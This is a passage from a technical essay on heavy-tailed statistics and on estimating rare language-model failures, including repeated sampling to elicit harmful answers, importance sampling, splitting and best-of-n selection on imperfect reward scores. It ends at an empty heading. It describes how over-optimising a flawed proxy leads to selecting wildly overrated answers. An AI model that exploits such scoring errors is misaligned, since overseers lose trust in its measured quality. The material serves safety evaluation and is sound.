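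For a million draws, ξ_n is about −0.04. With location and scale matched at the one-in-a-million level, the Gumbel formula is off by up to 0.009 and the penultimate formula by only 0.0006. A penultimate fit is excellent near the level for which it is calculated but misleading far beyond it. Here, the negative shape implies an upper limit of 9.9 standard deviations, whereas the Gaussian has no upper limit.

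Convergence can be even slower for joint extremes. Lugrin and colleagues study how large one quantity tends to be when another is extreme. For two correlated Gaussian quantities, the error shrinks only as ln ln n/√(ln n), and the parameters are still clearly different from their limits after the equivalent of more than a century of daily data.

### Fitting a power-law tail

The standard method for fitting power laws comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007; journal version 2009). They estimate the threshold and exponent, test whether the fit is plausible, and compare the power law with rival distributions. They use the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail exponent, so the exponents given here are theirs minus one.

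Analysts usually start by plotting the share of observations above x against x on log-log axes. Over a short range, many distributions besides power laws look roughly straight. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values above 15 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight. Fitting a line by least squares is even less reliable than judging by eye. For 10,000 values from a power law with exponent 1.5, regression on a histogram estimated the exponent as 0.39 with equal-width bins and 0.19 with logarithmic bins. The calculated standard errors, 0.05 and 0.02, were far too small to reveal the mistake.

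The Hill estimator avoids this problem. If X has a power-law tail above u, then ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. So if k observations x_1, …, x_k exceed u, the estimate is

α̂ = k / [ln(x_1/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

and its standard error is about α̂/√k. On the same 10,000 values it gave 1.50. Whole-number data need a correction, because applying this formula to counts with a minimum of 1 gave 3.46 when the truth was 1.5. Replacing u with u − ½ fixes most of the error when the minimum is 6 or more.

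Clauset and colleagues suggest having at least 50 observations above the threshold. That is enough for a stable calculation but too few to answer many practical questions. With 50 observations, an estimated exponent of 1.5 has a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. Showing that a tail with exponent 2.2 has finite variance requires more than 450 observations.

The formula P(X > x) ≈ (k/n)(x/u)^(−α̂) extends the tail estimate beyond the largest observation. Suppose that k = 100 of n = 10,000 observations exceed u, and the estimated exponent α̂ is 1.5. The formula then estimates that one draw in 100,000 exceeds 100 times u. Uncertainty in the exponent alone gives that estimate a 95% range of 41 to 247 times u, even if the power law is exact.

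All of this depends on the threshold. A low threshold lets in observations that don't follow the power law and biases the estimate, while a high one leaves too few observations. The usual diagnostic is a Hill plot, which shows α̂ for every possible threshold. A steady drift suggests bias and jagged movement is noise, so one looks for a flat stretch. Clauset and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted distributions. In a deliberately difficult test, where the data changed smoothly from an exponential to a power law, this method worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. Setting the threshold too low affected the estimates much more than setting it too high.

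To test the fit, they simulate many data sets from the fitted model, refit each one, and count how often the simulated gap is larger than the real one. They reject the power law if this happens at most 10% of the time. Passing the test means little in a small sample, because the lognormal and exponential samples with 100 or fewer observations usually passed too.

Finally, they compare the power law with each rival by calculating how probable the data are under each. The sign of the ratio's logarithm shows which fits better, and the logarithm's standard error shows whether the difference could be due to chance. Usefully, the test can also return "undecided".

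Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the first test. They rated the support for a power law "good" in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). They could rule out a lognormal for just one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web.

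### A lognormal that passes for a power law

A lognormal distribution whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 2 shows why the two are so hard to separate. Like all lognormals, it has finite variance. Its local exponent, the downward slope of the survival function on log-log axes, is φ(z)/(σ·Q(z)), where z = ln x/σ, and φ and Q are the standard Gaussian density and survival function. The table also gives the Hill estimator's limit with unlimited data above each point, and the shape ξ from the slope of h.

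| Share of values above x | x | Local exponent | Hill estimate | Local shape ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 44 | 55 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 740 | 403 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 32,000 | 2,981 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 22,026 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.35 |

In the limit, the exponent is infinite and ξ is zero. But at every depth in the table, the distribution looks like a power law whose exponent depends on how far out one looks.

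A researcher with 4,400 observations has about 100 above x = 55. The Hill estimate from those will be near 1.3 with a standard error of 0.13, which seems to establish that the variance is infinite. Another researcher with 3.2 million observations can set the threshold at x = 2,981, use the 100 observations above it, and get an estimate of about 2.2, which suggests that the variance is finite. Both follow the procedure correctly, but the first wrongly treats a slope measured at one depth as a property of the whole tail.

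The error grows with the distance extrapolated. Extrapolating from x = 55 with the exponent of 1.34 gives a probability of 1 in 136,000 of exceeding 22,026. The true probability is 1 in 3.5 million, so the extrapolation overstates it by a factor of about 26.

If α̂ rises steadily with the threshold, a power law fitted at a low threshold will overstate the far tail. A careful analyst therefore reports α̂ at several thresholds and extrapolates with both a power law and a lognormal. There is no need to decide which distribution is right if the two answers are close, but if they differ by a factor of 26, the analyst should tell readers that the data haven't settled the question.

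### Quantities with an upper limit

An estimated exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. The mean number of deaths in a war or a pandemic can't be infinite, because no event can kill more people than are alive. Any quantity with a finite maximum has a finite mean and variance. Its sample average can still be a very poor estimate of the mean, since almost all samples omit the rare events that contribute most to it.

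Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to respect the limit while still using extreme value theory. If Y lies between L and H, they define

Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

For values far below H, Z and Y are almost the same. With H at 7.7 billion people, a death toll of 150 million becomes 151.5 million. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity, so Z has no upper limit and can have a true power-law tail. One fits a generalised Pareto distribution to Z above a threshold, then transforms back to get the mean of Y. If the fit starts at L with scale σ and exponent α = 1/ξ, and c = ασ/H, the result is

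mean of Y above L = L + (H − L)·e^c·c^α·Γ(1 − α, c)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. They call this the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

One could instead cut the power law off at H and rescale the rest. Taleb and Cirillo object that this leaves substantial probability just below H and none above. Their version tapers off smoothly, but it still assumes that the power law continues from the largest observation almost all the way to H. No data support that assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

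### Wars and pandemics

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applied the method to 565 conflicts since the first century AD, with death tolls scaled up to the 2015 world population. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, it estimated ξ at 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, or a tail exponent of about 0.63. Clauset and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.7 using battle deaths per head in wars from 1816 to 1980, though they couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution.

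The average death toll above the threshold was 17.7 million, and the published shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. At other thresholds the ratio runs from 1.85 to 2.88. Taleb later wrote that the true mean is likely to be "at least three times" the sample mean, which is more than any of these ratios. Putting the published parameters into the formula gives about 30 million, not 36.9 million, and moving ξ by one standard error either way gives 22 to 42 million. All of these estimates are above the sample mean, but the size of the correction is much less certain than its direction.

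Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, repeated the exercise for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. They estimated ξ at 1.62 from the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The sample average above that threshold was 13.9 million deaths, and they reported a shadow mean of 20.1 million. Using the shadow mean raised the average over all 72 epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

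These figures seem to contain a mistake that understates the risk. The estimated scale for excesses over 200,000 is 1.17 million deaths. The 20.1 million figure results only from using a scale of 0.21 million, which describes the distribution of all 72 epidemics, not the excesses. With the 1.17 million scale, the mean above the threshold is about 57 million, and the average over all 72 epidemics is about 20 million.

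Neither number is very reliable. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values below 1, for which even the transformed data have a finite mean. If ξ moves by one standard error and the scale stays fixed, the mean above the threshold goes from 14 million to 147 million. Cirillo and Taleb checked their estimate by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and it barely moved. But the Hill estimator and its relatives depend on logarithms, and a 20% change is tiny on a log scale when the data span five orders of magnitude. The check shows that small recording errors have little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't test whether 25 epidemics are enough data.

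If no epidemic could kill more than 150 million people, a toll that none in the data exceeded, the mean of the same fitted tail would fall from 57 million to about 13 million, which is close to the sample average. All of the difference comes from death tolls between 150 million and the entire world population.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the power law itself. He fitted a lognormal with σ = 3.58 to all 72 epidemics, and it fitted well (p = 0.95). He then simulated data from it and found the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of an infinite mean. For example, if the mean is finite, the ratio of the largest observation to the sum goes to zero as the sample grows. The ratio doesn't get close to zero in the real data, but it doesn't in the simulated data either, even though the lognormal has a finite mean, because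 with such a large σ the convergence is far too slow to see in 72 observations.

Corral also found that the estimated exponent rises with the threshold, as it does for any lognormal. At a threshold of 33,000 deaths he got 0.344, and his fitted lognormal predicts a Hill estimate of 0.35 there. He could reject the power law in favour of the lognormal when he included smaller epidemics, but not when he used only the 21 with more than about 350,000 deaths.

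The two fits differ less in practice than in theory, where one distribution has an infinite mean and the other doesn't. Capping Corral's lognormal at the world population gives an average of about 14 million deaths over all the epidemics, compared with about 20 million from the corrected shadow mean. Both are several times the sample average of 4.9 million. Neither fit is based on any evidence about epidemics much larger than the Black Death, and knowledge of biology and public health seems more useful there than another statistical test.

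Selection bias is also a problem for both analyses. Historians are far more likely to have recorded an epidemic that killed 10 million people than one that killed 300,000, especially outside Europe and Asia. Leaving out moderate-sized epidemics would make the tail look heavier than it is and raise the calculated average.

### Whether to forecast a single number

The pandemic estimates became part of an argument about COVID-19 forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that early forecasts of cases and deaths had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their explanation, which includes poor data, wrong modelling assumptions, high sensitivity of the estimates, groupthink and selective reporting. Better forecasters could correct most of these faults.

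Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that the failure was in forecasting a single number at all. They argued that the mean of such a heavy-tailed quantity is so far from typical outcomes that one almost never observes a value near it, so even a correct forecast of the mean will look wrong nearly every time. They also argued that someone managing a risk to a whole society needs to know about the extremes, which a point forecast leaves out.

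A simple model of an epidemic suggests that both sides are describing the same problem. Suppose infections grow exponentially at an uncertain rate, which has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 20% a day and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After 40 days, the logarithm of the number of infections has a standard deviation of 40 × 0.05 = 2. The number of infections is then lognormal with σ = 2, as in the earlier example, so its mean is 7.4 times its median and the outcome falls below the mean 84% of the time. The high sensitivity that Ioannidis and colleagues describe makes the outcome heavy-tailed.

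Better data would still help a great deal. Cutting the uncertainty in the growth rate to 1 percentage point reduces σ to 0.4, and the mean is then only 8% above the median. A point forecast can therefore be reasonable for deaths over the next week in an epidemic with well-measured growth. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo have the stronger case on the size of the next pandemic, where there is nothing comparable to measure. Their argument doesn't rule out forecasting the probability of more than a million deaths, or a range of outcomes, and later checking whether those forecasts were well calibrated.

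In his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo gives a rule for when to stop relying on averages. He treats quantities with a tail exponent of 1 or less as unpredictable and, following Taleb, those with an exponent up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice. The 2.5 cutoff is stricter than the mathematics requires. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of exactly 2.5, matching the typical error of a Gaussian average never takes more than about six times as much data. But the cutoff is sensible as an allowance for uncertainty, because an analyst has only an estimate of the exponent. With 50 observations in the tail, an estimate of 2.5 has a 95% interval that goes down to about 1.8, where the variance is infinite.

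### Losses from accidents and attacks

Taleb and Cirillo list estimating operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failure, among the uses of the shadow mean. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its worth is the upper limit. The same limit applies to a company's own losses from a cyberattack or an accident involving an AI system, but not to the harm done to other people, for which the upper limit may be much higher.

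Suppose an insurer has records of 50 losses above $1 million, and the Hill estimate of the power-law exponent is 0.9, with a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 1.15. The table gives the average size of a loss above $1 million if the power law holds up to a cap and larger losses are counted as equal to the cap.

| Tail exponent | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $30 million | $159 million |
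| 0.9 | $11 million | $23 million |
| 1.15 | $5 million | $6 million |

Raising the cap a hundredfold changes the average little if the exponent is 1.15, but multiplies it by five if the exponent is 0.65. The insurer can't tell from 50 losses which row applies, so a premium based on the middle row could be far too low.

More years of records would narrow the interval only if the losses kept coming from the same distribution. That is doubtful for AI systems, because developers replace the models and customers give them new tasks and permissions. An insurer could instead pool losses from many companies over a short period, but one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at all of them at once, and those losses wouldn't be independent. Any tail fit, including the kind that Jones and colleagues use to extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, needs the same checks for a stable distribution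 and independent observations.

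## Measuring failures too rare for an ordinary test

Fitting the tail of a distribution requires some large observations, but a safety test often ends with no failures. Such a test still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound is usually far too weak for a system that will handle billions of queries. A tighter estimate requires either many more samples or a method that makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase.

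### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a developer needs three million clean runs. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

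The approximation is good even for small tests. With 30 runs and no failures, it gives a bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%. The assumptions are a bigger problem. If the test consists of 1,000 variants of a few templates, with the design effect of 7.7 that Qiu's maths problems had, it is equivalent to about 130 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%. The bound also applies only to queries like those in the test.

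Estimating a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. An estimate from n runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), where p is the failure probability and np is the expected number of failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) suggests about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. That gives ten expected failures and a relative error of about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes ten million samples.

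### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Failure rates also differ between queries. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given query makes a model produce a specified behaviour. Angell and colleagues estimated it by drawing 10,000 answers to each harmful request. When they went from one answer per request to 10,000, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

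Some of this increase may come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and each request gets 10,000 answers, it will flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if the tested model never does anything harmful. A study with this many samples per request therefore needs a judge with a very low false-positive rate, or people to check the flagged answers.

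The reversal between Llama and Qwen occurs because Llama seems to have had fewer requests than Qwen with an elicitation probability above about one in 1,000, but more above one in 10,000. A request will probably produce a harmful answer within k samples if its elicitation probability is well above 1/k, and probably won't if it is well below. The share of requests with a harmful answer after k samples is therefore roughly the share with an elicitation probability above 1/k.

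Llama does not necessarily give more harmful answers in total across all users. That total depends on the average elicitation probability, which a few high-probability requests can dominate. The share of requests that eventually fail is more useful to someone worried about a persistent user.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each answer a weight to undo the alteration. Let m(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With k answers x_1, …, x_k from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's failure probability p is

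p̂ = (1/k) · [h(x_1)·m(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + h(x_k)·m(x_k)/q(x_k)]

This is correct on average at every k, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Its variance is

(1/k) · [Σ h(x)·m(x)²/q(x) − p²]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The variance is zero if q is proportional to m among the harmful answers and zero elsewhere, but nobody can construct that model without already knowing p.

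Suppose the original model's failure probability p is one in 100,000, and the altered model fails 10% of the time but produces the various harmful answers in the same proportions as the original. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 1/10,000, and 1,000 samples from the altered model give a relative error of 9.5%. Sampling directly from the original model would require about 11 million samples to match this.

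Suppose there are two kinds of failure, each with a probability of five in a million. The altered model produces the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million samples. An answer of the second kind then has a weight of 5, and the variance is about 2.5 times that of direct sampling. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 samples, no failures of the second kind will appear. The estimate will then be about five in a million, half the true rate, with a calculated error of only 10%. The estimator is unbiased only because the other 0.1% of runs give estimates that are far too high.

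Long answers make the weights less stable. An answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum and often close to Gaussian, which makes the weights roughly lognormal. If the log weights of the altered model's harmful answers have a standard deviation of σ, the effective number of those answers falls by a factor of e^(σ²), which is about 55 for σ = 2.

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour, as the formula suggests.

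The comparison with direct sampling gives little evidence about the accuracy of importance-sampling estimates for probabilities much below one in 10,000. Each direct estimate used 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers. A request with a true harmful-answer rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high. For one request to Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 × 10^(−12), but for a paraphrase it was 0.0015. Wording can clearly matter a great deal, but the first estimate might also be far too low because the altered model did not produce the original model's most likely kind of failure.

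One safeguard is to mix the two models. If 10% of whole answers come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance is at most ten times that of direct sampling. Angell and colleagues instead mix the models token by token. With the same 10% share, the ratio for each token is at most 10, but the limit on the weight of a 100-token answer is 10^100, so the variance is finite but may still be large.

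In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do without a separate altered model. They sample from the original distribution multiplied by e^(−λφ(x)), where φ(x) is a score for the whole answer and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. They repeatedly cut an answer at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result by a rule that produces this distribution in the long run.

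Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it wrote text that was very hard to read. Both their method and direct sampling used about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced about 4 million completions but almost no data in the tails, while the biased samples gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer. But the method is only guaranteed to work in the long run, so this guarantee is also asymptotic. When they doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by almost as much as their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which seems fair, though they had no independent measurements of events that rare.

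### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting takes a different approach, dividing one rare event into a series of more common ones. If S is a score that reaches L_K when the model fails, and L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K are intermediate levels, then

P(S ≥ L_K) = P(S ≥ L_1) · P(S ≥ L_2 | S ≥ L_1) · … · P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1))

An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the stage before. The estimate is the product of the nine measured probabilities. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, its relative error is about √(9 × 9/1,000), or 28%. That takes 9,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 12 billion for the same error. In practice, the samples within a stage are copies of samples that passed earlier stages, so they aren't independent and the error is larger.

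Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partly written answers. Their method starts with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N, which the unaltered model extends from one checkpoint to the next. At each checkpoint, the method sorts the answers into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure and gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies. The copies in a bin share its total weight equally. After the last checkpoint, the model finishes the answers, and the estimated probability of failure is the total weight of those that fail.

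Suppose 1% of answers have a certain opening, one in 1,000 of those fails, and no other answers fail. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so the expected number of failures in 2,000 direct samples is 0.02. If the method instead puts 1,000 copies in the bin with the risky opening, the expected number of failures is one, with a weight of 0.00001. The variance of the estimated failure rate is about 50 times smaller than with direct sampling. The method would save nothing if the failing answers looked like all the others until the last word.

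Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for every N and any choice of bins, and that it becomes Gaussian as N grows if each bin keeps a fixed share of the copies. Only the first result holds for small runs, and an unbiased estimate can still be zero in most of them. Their method has an advantage over importance sampling because all the text comes from the original model. If the definition of failure changes, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate, whereas an altered model built for the old definition may rarely produce failures under the new one.

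### Tests with known probabilities

These methods are most useful where direct sampling is impractical, which is also where they are hardest to check. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using very small models. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a model choose one particular token as its next output. Their inputs were random, whereas Angell and colleagues fixed the request and sampled the answers.

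Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers and eight types of input. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each type, then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had about 65,000 model calls. Converting their mean squared errors on a log scale gives the typical factor by which each method missed:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
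|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian fitted to the model's output scores | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined internal activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated independently | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk over whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Gaussian method, which extrapolates from the middle of a distribution to its tail, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The recombination method splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent. With many more samples, its error levelled off higher than importance sampling's because it was converging to the wrong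 answer.

Importance sampling did best, but even its typical error was a factor of four to seven. Wu and Hilton reduced every method's error by calibrating its estimates with other tokens' true probabilities, which an analyst of a real system wouldn't have. They note that importance sampling would fail completely if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, because nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random would still give the probability easily.

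Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark to test splitting on internal activations. Their method starts from a fitted distribution of activations, and drawing more samples does not correct errors in that distribution. During tuning, a Gaussian version typically had about five times the loss of a heavier-tailed Student-t version. Some of the activations the method finds may also correspond to no real input.

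Without the calibration step, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method ranked first depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates. Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a family of losses that are finite at zero and whose penalty for underestimates can be adjusted. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and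 nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

The "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of its reference value at about 48%. This error is too small to explain the differences between methods, but it matters for any score that gives the rarest events extra weight.

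### Why repeated attempts produce a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But the share of a benchmark's problems still unsolved after k attempts often falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by averaging over problems of different difficulty.

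Let f(p) be the density of p across problems. The expected unsolved share is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

Suppose p has a Beta(a, b) distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). (These a and b have nothing to do with the exponents in a scaling law.) The integral is then

F(k) = Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function and the approximation holds for large k. The exponent depends only on a, which determines how many problems have p near zero. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share is proportional to k^(−a).

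The power law can continue forever only if there are problems with p arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest value is p_min, the power law ends near k = 1/p_min, and beyond that F(k) falls roughly as (1 − p_min)^k. The table uses a = 1/2 and b = 1, first with no minimum and then with all problems with p below one in 10,000 removed.

| Attempts | Unsolved, no minimum | Unsolved, minimum of one in 10,000 |
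|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% | 0.000002% |

The second column leaves out only the hardest 1% of problems. This makes little difference at 100 attempts, but at 100,000 it changes the answer by a factor of about 100,000. If those problems were instead impossible (p = 0), the curve would level off at 1%. In a benchmark of 313 problems, about three problems would determine which of these forecasts is right.

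In a safety test, "solving" a problem means producing a harmful answer, and F(k) is the share of requests that have produced no harmful answer after k samples. Ten thousand samples per request provide very little information about elicitation probabilities (p) far below one in 10,000, so a forecast for a million samples depends on an assumption about them. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting the distribution of p instead of a straight line through the averages. They report that this predicts the exponent as accurately with 100 to 10,000 times less computing, but it still requires assuming the distribution's shape near zero.

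### From 50% reliability to 99%

The same averaging affects forecasts of how reliably a model completes long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

If an AI model fails at a constant rate λ per minute of task length, it completes a task of t minutes with probability e^(−λt). Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln 2/λ. Its 80% horizon is −ln 0.8/λ, which is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Toby Ord proposed this constant-rate model for METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025).

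The pairs that METR first published for three models in 2025 all have lower ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

These estimates are imprecise. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. METR raised the estimate to 320 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), then in March made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is too vague to calculate a ratio from.

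Low ratios are expected if failure rates differ between tasks. If the rates are exponentially distributed, averaging e^(−λt) over them gives a success rate of 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the ratio is exactly 0.25. A ratio of 0.09 requires more variation, with many tasks that the model almost never fails and some that it fails quickly.

The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For the Opus 4.5 pair, a constant failure rate that matches the 50% horizon gives 4.2 minutes. A Gamma distribution of failure rates that matches both the 50% and 80% horizons gives 46 seconds. METR's method fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and the logistic curve through both points gives 7 seconds. The last two curves give the same horizons at 50% and 80% but differ more than sixfold at 99%.

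Anyone who needs 99% reliability on ten-minute tasks should test ten-minute tasks directly. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. The tasks also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 1% of them reject correct solutions, even a flawless model will fail about three in 300.

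## Predicting what strong optimisation of an imperfect score does

A scoring error that affects one answer in 1,000 matters far more when a developer generates thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one than when someone takes a single answer from a model, because a wildly overrated answer is chosen whenever it appears. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Limit theorems make this precise for unlimited selection, but they predict opposite outcomes depending on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. A real system may stop selecting long before either outcome is visible.

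### Picking the best of n

Let V be an answer's true value and X the error in its score, so the proxy score is U = V + X. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n answers independently, and a reward model trained to predict human preferences scores them. The developer keeps the answer with the highest U.

Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The expected true value of the selected answer is then

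m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 1.77 for n = 16, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. If the two variances are equal, selection on the proxy achieves 71% of what selection on the true value would, at every n. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but more selection always helps.

To measure how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over answers from the new distribution, in units called nats. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

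K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the selected answer, u is the largest of n uniform draws, which has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over selected answers gives the formula.

The derivation assumes that ties never happen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that for a model with finitely many possible answers, the formula is only an upper bound. It is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers. In their example of a model with two equally likely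 answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

The divergence also limits the possible gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if V is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no method that moves the model by K nats can raise the expected true value by more than σ√(2K). Their proof uses the inequality

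t · (gain in V) ≤ K + ln E[e^(t(V − μ))]

for every t > 0, where μ is the mean of V and the expectation is over the original model's answers. For a Gaussian the last term is t²σ²/2, and t = √(2K)/σ gives the result. At n = 100 the limit is 2.69σ, and best-of-n with a perfect proxy reaches 2.51σ, so it uses its divergence efficiently. For a heavy-tailed quantity, E[e^(tX)] is infinite for every t > 0 and the inequality gives no limit at all.

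### The limit theorems

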